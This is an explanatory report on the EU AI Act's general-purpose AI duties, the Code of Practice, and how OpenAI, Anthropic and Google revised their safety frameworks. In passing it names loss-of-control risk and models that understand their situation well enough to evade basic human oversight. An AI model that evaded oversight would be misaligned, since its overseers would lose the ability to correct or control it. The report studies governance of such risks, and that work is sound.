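# Early evidence on changes in AI developers' safety practice after the EU general-purpose AI obligations took effect

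## What do the EU rules require, and which developers signed the code?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act regulates AI products in the European Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or policing, but one chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The duties in that chapter fall on the provider, which in practice means the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

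Providers have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. To help providers comply, the Commission published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Most large American and European developers signed it.

It is harder to tell whether the rules and the code have changed how developers test and safeguard their models, partly because developers write much of the public evidence themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It is usually built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a single model. Developers were producing both before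 the EU rules applied, and SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Any claim about the effect of the EU rules therefore depends on a judgement about what developers would have done without them.

### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model and contains four duties, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' decisions to opt out of having their works mined. It must also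 publish a summary of its training content, which is the only item that has to be public. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the stricter tier.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, but the Commission gave a rough one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

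The stricter tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, shows the article with the 2026 changes marked). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model in the tier on its own initiative, using other criteria.

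Article 55 gives providers in this tier further duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

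The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires little else. It does not specify which tests to run, how thorough they must be or how much risk is too much, so developers could comply in many different ways. The Code provides the detail on these points.

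### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also rewrote parts of Articles 111 and 113, which set the Act's starting dates, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

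Thin documentation for a model from the spring of 2025 is therefore not a breach until August 2027 at the earliest. For the first year, providers had duties but faced no threat of a fine. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and these remain its first choice. It can now also demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

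### What the Code asks for

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025). Two of its three chapters add detail to Article 53. The Transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, in which developers that sign the Code record a model's design, training, data and energy use. They keep the form for ten years and need not publish it. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories commit not to bypass paywalls when they crawl the web for training data, to obey machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt files, and to answer complaints from rights holders.

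The Safety and Security chapter adds detail to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Signatories complete its cycle of commitments before releasing a model and repeat it when the model or its use changes substantially. The details below come from *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

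The cycle starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which contains the signatory's rules for managing systemic risk. The Framework states when the company will run evaluations, how it sorts risks into tiers, who is responsible for what, and when it expects its models to exceed the highest risk tier they have reached. The company must finalize the Framework at least two weeks before launch, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it, and review it at least once a year. The Framework can differ from the safety framework the company publishes on its website.

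Next the company identifies risks. It draws up its own inventory and writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, but four risks are on every signatory's list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
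- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The company then tests the model for each risk. It can use benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. If testers make too little effort, a dangerous model may appear safe. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a verbal rating.

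The company compares its risk estimate with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. The criteria must include measurable tiers, at least one of which none of the company's models has reached. They must also include a safety margin in case tests don't bring out a model's full abilities, new abilities emerge later or users get around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead and must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, then assess the risk again. The weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. It must justify them, but the Code sets no common limit on risk, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions in good faith.

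Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and giving users access in stages. Signatories must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft for as long as the weights are private.

Before release, the company files a Model Report with the AI Office, explaining how it assessed the model's risks and why it judged them acceptable. The public gets at most a summary. After release, the company monitors the model, partly by giving independent evaluators free access to it. It may not retaliate against those who test the model and publish in good faith. If a serious incident disrupts critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it. The company updates the Framework with what it learns from monitoring and incidents, which can also lead to a new round of assessment.

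Some of the code's requirements were still open to interpretation well after companies had signed it. Commitment 8 requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among people who oversee it, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide independent assurance. How to do this was still unclear enough in October 2026 that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis with a detailed checklist.

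### What a signature is worth

It is wrong, or at least too strong, to say that signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", as commentators sometimes do. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes much the same mistake when it says that EU regulators will assume that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements.

In EU product law, a presumption of conformity means that authorities must treat a product that meets a harmonised standard as lawful unless they can show otherwise. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Articles 53 and 55 attach the presumption only to harmonised standards. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but this carries less legal weight than the presumption. The Code's drafters wrote that adherence is not conclusive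 evidence of compliance. Parliament and Council confirmed in July 2026, in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and is not binding, but this one matches the binding text. The same law removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the views of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board have found this Code adequate.

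Signing the Code has mostly practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and would treat those that could not carry out every measure immediately as acting in good faith. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as a signatory, but it must report its measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Companies that rejected the Code, such as Meta, therefore still have a reason to measure their practice against it, which makes it harder to compare signatories with non-signatories. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

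### Who signed, and why

The European Commission first counted 26 signatories to the code, according to a Euronews report from the day before the duties began (Kroet, 2025). The list on the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 28 in April 2026 and 21 full signatories as of September 2026. Between those dates, AI Studio Delta joined the list and eight little-known names, including Accexible and Lawise, disappeared from it, with no explanation published there. The best-known of the 21 are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

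The signatory totals are weak evidence about safety practice because the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to most small providers unless they opt in. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations signed a different code, on telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content.

Signatories differed in their enthusiasm for the Code. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that the company had long championed. Google signed later that month, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. His particular concerns were departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

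xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety" but called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions overreach.

Meta is the only large Western developer to have publicly refused the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories. Articles 53 and 55 still apply to all three companies for any model they place on the EU market that falls within the relevant tier.

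## What were developers already doing before August 2025?

By August 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and the leading developers were already testing new models for dangerous abilities. To count as an effect of the EU rules, a change has to go beyond these existing practices, which differed a lot between companies.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one in September of that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and the UK government was still adding names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

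The Seoul commitments were voluntary but had a target date. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that 13 companies besides the three leaders intended to publish frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) counted twelve frameworks: those of the three leaders plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR left out similar documents that IBM and Samsung had published. Mistral AI, a signatory of the full Code, is not among the twelve.

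The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the twelve frameworks to 2025. METR already had all twelve in March, so those from 2025 must have appeared in the first three months of the year, well before the European Commission published the final Code in July. The Seoul target date explains this timing better than the AI Act does. Developers may have acted partly in anticipation of the EU rules, since the Commission had published a second draft of the Code in December 2024.

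### What the frameworks contained

METR took nine elements common to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and checked which of the newer frameworks also had them. These are its results for March 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for updating the framework | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | Cohere |
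| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 10 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

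Five companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Cohere and Nvidia had three each. The least common elements were promises to stop developing a dangerous model and to draw out a model's full abilities in tests.

The frameworks also covered different risks. Eleven of the twelve dealt with biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only OpenAI and Nvidia listed persuasion or manipulation, and OpenAI left it out of the next version of its framework.

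METR's December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies, and none of its counts differs from the March figure by more than two. Even these small rises may overstate the change. METR newly credits Cohere with deployment safeguards and Nvidia with conditions for halting development, but it lists both companies' frameworks under the same titles as before, so it may have read the same text more generously.

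*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in sectors such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry and differ from the Code's. But the study also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. A framework can therefore include a condition for halting development without committing the company to halt, so a count of its elements doesn't show how firm its commitments are.

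Some evidence suggests that thresholds affected what companies did. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, notes that the companies behind Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided that their model might have reached a threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards as a precaution. All three models came out before 2 August 2025, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already testing models, comparing them with thresholds and strengthening safeguards.

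### How far the draft Code matched company documents

The most direct comparison between the Code and earlier practice is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the final Code. For each of the Code's safety and security measures, Stelling, Yang and colleagues collected passages that seemed relevant from the public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, of more than a dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for the majority of measures.

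The finding is based on the third draft of the Code, which had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final version has ten, after much merging and rewording, so the finding applies to it only approximately.

A matching quotation shows that a company had publicly described something close to the measure, which is enough to rebut a claim that nobody in the industry had thought of it or considered it feasible. It doesn't show that the company did what it described, did it well or did it for every model, and the study was not meant to test legal compliance. A passage in a model card is better evidence of practice than one in a safety framework, because it normally reports work on a particular model, while a framework passage is usually a promise about the future. The method can also miss some practices, because companies do some work, especially on security, that they never describe in public.

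Developers' documents and conduct can differ widely on the security of model weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covered weight security, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on weight security. The two findings concern different sets of promises, so they do not contradict each other, but they are a reason to treat quotations from company documents with caution.

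A measure could also meet the five-company threshold even if most of the more than a dozen companies in the sample had nothing to quote on it, and the five could differ from one measure to the next. This helps explain why CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, could describe the safety chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices" when most of its draft measures had precedents. Good practice existed before August 2025, but it was scattered across companies, and no company had all of it. The scores from Stelling, Murray and colleagues are consistent with this. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

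### Measures with little precedent

New behaviour is most informative where few companies had done anything similar before. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, lists where he thought the final Code went beyond current practice. He had given feedback on the drafts and strongly favoured the result, so his list may be generous. The table below includes the items on his list that are consistent with the other evidence, along with several he did not include. The wording of the requirements follows the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

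| Requirement in the final Code | Earlier practice |
|---|---|
| Model how each risk could lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity | Companies typically only compared test results with capability thresholds (Papadatos) |
| Estimate when models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | Not among METR's nine common elements |
| Assess harmful manipulation | Two of twelve frameworks in March 2025 listed it (METR) |
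| Use open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour | Most companies scored near zero on finding unknown risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) |
| Give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards | The leading companies said they would explore outside oversight (METR) |
| Make someone responsible for monitoring risk, and someone for independent assurance | Median score of 0% for an executive risk officer; seven of twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) |
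| Send the AI Office a Model Report and reports of serious incidents | No such duty existed |

The scores by Stelling, Murray and colleagues date from December 2025, and some of the frameworks they cover are from after August. The scores still help show which commitments were missing before August, because a commitment missing in December was probably missing in July too, unless the company had dropped it in between.

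Two of Papadatos's candidates are weaker. He counts the requirement to define risk tiers beforehand as an advance, but nine of the twelve frameworks already had capability thresholds. Only the requirement that the tiers be measurable is new. Existing thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no criteria for recognising the condition, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. He also counts the Security Goal, a statement of which attackers a company's security should withstand. The leading frameworks already included commitments to strengthen protection for model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves, so a signatory could meet much of this requirement by rewording its existing commitments.

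Even the stronger candidates vary in how much new work they require. OpenAI was already rating its models on a scale from low to critical, so a verbal risk rating from OpenAI would be poor evidence of change. A calculated probability of harm would be much better evidence. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have done enough on risk roles if, among other things, an executive who does not also run research or product development monitors the risks. The company may choose a different structure if it suits its organisation. Anthropic, which scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, had less to change than its competitors. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail.

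The requirement about outside evaluators is more specific than anything in METR's list. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and give them access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, if there is one. Signatories must also give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals of dangerous requests can conceal how much a model knows. A company is exempt from these requirements if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

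The Model Report overlaps heavily with existing model cards, as Papadatos acknowledges, but it goes further in some respects. The company must state the conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to present only flattering examples. Frameworks need a changelog that explains every revision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues had found that some companies weakened their commitments without giving a clear reason, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The changelog addresses this problem.

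### Why the Code resembles earlier practice

The resemblance is mostly deliberate. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who chaired the drafting describe the safety chapter as the product of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and other experts. The opening statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions workshops held specifically for providers. Developers therefore helped write the standard they would later sign, and the drafters had a dozen published frameworks to work from.

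The Code's definitions also tie it to industry practice. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available at a given time, so the standard would fall if those providers became less careful. The drafters partly guarded against this by requiring the "state of the art" for Frameworks, model evaluations and risk modelling, which they defined as the forefront of research and governance, beyond best practice. How demanding this requirement is depends on how the AI Office interprets it.

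A developer with a good framework could therefore comply with large parts of the Code by reorganising its documents. METR's template, for example, draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on the common elements of existing frameworks, and the two fit together in a single policy with little conflict. A company that publishes such a document after August 2025 may have the same safety practices as before.

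Supporters of the Code can reply that codifying existing practice is still worthwhile because companies can abandon voluntary promises with few consequences. Events after the 2023 Bletchley summit give this argument some support. Four major developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Code requires each signatory to review its Framework yearly, record any failures to follow it and plan how to fix them. A signatory can still loosen its Framework, but it must explain the change to a regulator with powers to act.

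Amazon's and xAI's March 2025 frameworks had no conditions for halting development. Both companies have since signed the Code's safety chapter, which includes such a condition, so this was a new commitment for them, at least on paper. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a similar promise, so the Code's main effect on them would be to stop them from dropping it. That effect is hard to detect because their commitments would stay the same.

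## How did developers' published safety frameworks change?

Since August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added procedures for reassessing their models and deciding whether the risks are acceptable, much as the Code requires. Some older commitments became weaker over the same period. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and Google made one of its capability thresholds less precise.

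Most of the changes came well after the EU duties began. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's spring 2025 documents as current. Only Google had issued a new version.

| Company | In force on 2 August 2025 | Published since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), alongside the older document |
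| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, version 2 in July 2026); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) |

### Scores before most of the revisions

The framework scores from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI predate most of these revisions, so they can serve as a baseline. The team sorted its 65 criteria into four groups of equal weight. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. A company got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" an action.

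| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice of any company on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the best available practice is widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. Google scored below the median on governance, so it could have raised its score a lot just by describing who decides what.

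The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that set its thresholds far too high could score well. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's 2026 document, so they can't show whether the newer documents are better.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI left its older framework in place and put its new commitments in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. This document is both the safety framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53 and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the company gives the AI Office under the Code.

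Several of the procedures follow the Code closely. OpenAI now documents why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group contributes to this justification, as do outside experts "as available and appropriate". If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI used that phrase before the Code was final, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an April announcement in which it promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard.

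OpenAI records its assessment in a Model Report. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models, but it may decide to leave them alone. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model qualifies for the Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

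It will also update a report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined the case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or further training that makes the model more capable.

OpenAI also gave its European subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, a formal role. The subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The document does not make clear whether the Irish directors could block a release.

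OpenAI assesses at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate. Specifically for the EU Code, it promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has failed to follow the framework. It will also publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update.

The 2026 document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which limits the term to events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The new document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, the same figures as in SB 53. It is unclear whether this change will lead OpenAI to act sooner, because its risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat, and contain no casualty figures.

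Under its framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and this "may include" independent evaluators. The Code requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless they qualify for an exemption. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change between versions, traces OpenAI's softer approach to April 2025, when the company replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that left third-party evaluation to its discretion.

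OpenAI's 2026 public summary therefore did not restore the older promise of outside evaluation. The full Framework may contain firmer commitments, and OpenAI has to follow the Code however it words the summary. But people who can read only the summary cannot hold the company to such a promise.

### Anthropic's document for regulators

Anthropic also has two documents, though it is less explicit about which one is meant to meet the EU rules. When it decided to sign the Code in July 2025, Anthropic described the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement did not name the EU rules. It listed cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control as risks the framework covers, but not harmful manipulation, which the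 Code also lists.

The compliance framework nevertheless appears to be Anthropic's public document for the EU as well. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's new documents as intended to meet SB 53 and the EU rules. The changelog, which Zhu reproduces, supports this reading. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories" and introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, whereas SB 53 refers to catastrophic risk. By July 2026 Anthropic listed manipulation among the framework's subjects.

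When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance framework were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Outsiders could read the changelog but could not check it against those versions.

### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's voluntary policy changed much more. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and specified the safeguards a model would need at each one. They also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

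The commitment had been getting weaker for some time. The first version, from September 2023, said that Anthropic would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 Anthropic changed part of this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures. It still promised to pause the training of comparable or more capable models until it had the required security. But Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely.

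Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its current protections, known as ASL-3, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights is now in the second group. Anthropic keeps a narrow version of its pause commitment, which applies only if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In that case, it will delay development or deployment as needed. It defines "highly capable" as able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

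Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on every leading developer. It argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It also says the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had passed a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the highest security standards are not currently achievable.

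The argument about incentives is serious, because it is hard for a company to honestly conduct an assessment that could stop its main product. But it applies to any threshold with consequences that could hurt a company's business, including those in the Code. It also supports giving someone else the decision, which version 3.0 leaves with Anthropic.

Anthropic removed other things as well:

- It replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with a single one, equivalent to the higher of the two, at which a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one.
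- It no longer commits to writing an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks at the lower threshold to an acceptable level.
- Radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the policy, as did references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment without being a formal category.

The last of these matters less than it appears to, because the compliance framework covers all three risks.

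In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Unlike a system card, the report also gives an overall judgement of the risk and explains why Anthropic decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund consider its contents broadly consistent with what companies report to the AI Office under the Code. Anthropic therefore publishes an explanation that the Code requires companies to give only to the AI Office.

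The second addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" but says they are not hard commitments. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and cost about the same.

Outside review is the weakest of the additions. An independent party must review a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" under the demanding definition above and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to risks other companies have already created, the report must be approved by its board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect directors.

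Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They would rather a company admit its constraints than make a promise it would break, and they think the Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly make up for the weaker commitments. They still worry that other companies will copy those commitments without the extra transparency. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

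The Code did not prevent this change, but Anthropic is still bound by the similar commitment it made by signing the Code. Under Measure 4.2, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories base their decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. That duty now rests on an arrangement between Anthropic and the AI Office rather than on a voluntary policy that anyone could quote.

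Anthropic's framework and the Code could still conflict. Williams and Freund note that a Risk Report lets Anthropic say that the industry as a whole poses an unacceptable risk and release its model anyway. Under the Code, Anthropic can release the model only if it judges the risk from that model to be acceptable. Each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, so whether the two conflict in practice depends largely on how far the AI Office lets companies excuse a risk by pointing to their competitors.

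### Google's two revisions

Google kept a single document and revised it twice. Version 3.0 came out in September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began. It defines one threshold more vaguely, which makes it harder to tell whether a Google model has crossed it. Google had previously defined a dangerous level of AI-assisted research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure, even though Google's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions.

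The second revision was mostly an improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds a lower set of thresholds called tracked capability levels. The existing "critical" levels mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The tracked levels cover significant but not severe harm and lead to a lighter version of the same assessment. Google has set two tracked levels so far, one for help with CBRN weapons and one for models that understand their situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

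Version 3.1 also sets out Google's risk management in five steps:

1. Google identifies risks that could be significant or severe and writes scenarios of how they might happen.
2. It tests the model against its thresholds to estimate the risk without safeguards.
3. It applies safeguards and security measures.
4. It assesses how much risk remains.
5. It decides whether that risk is acceptable.

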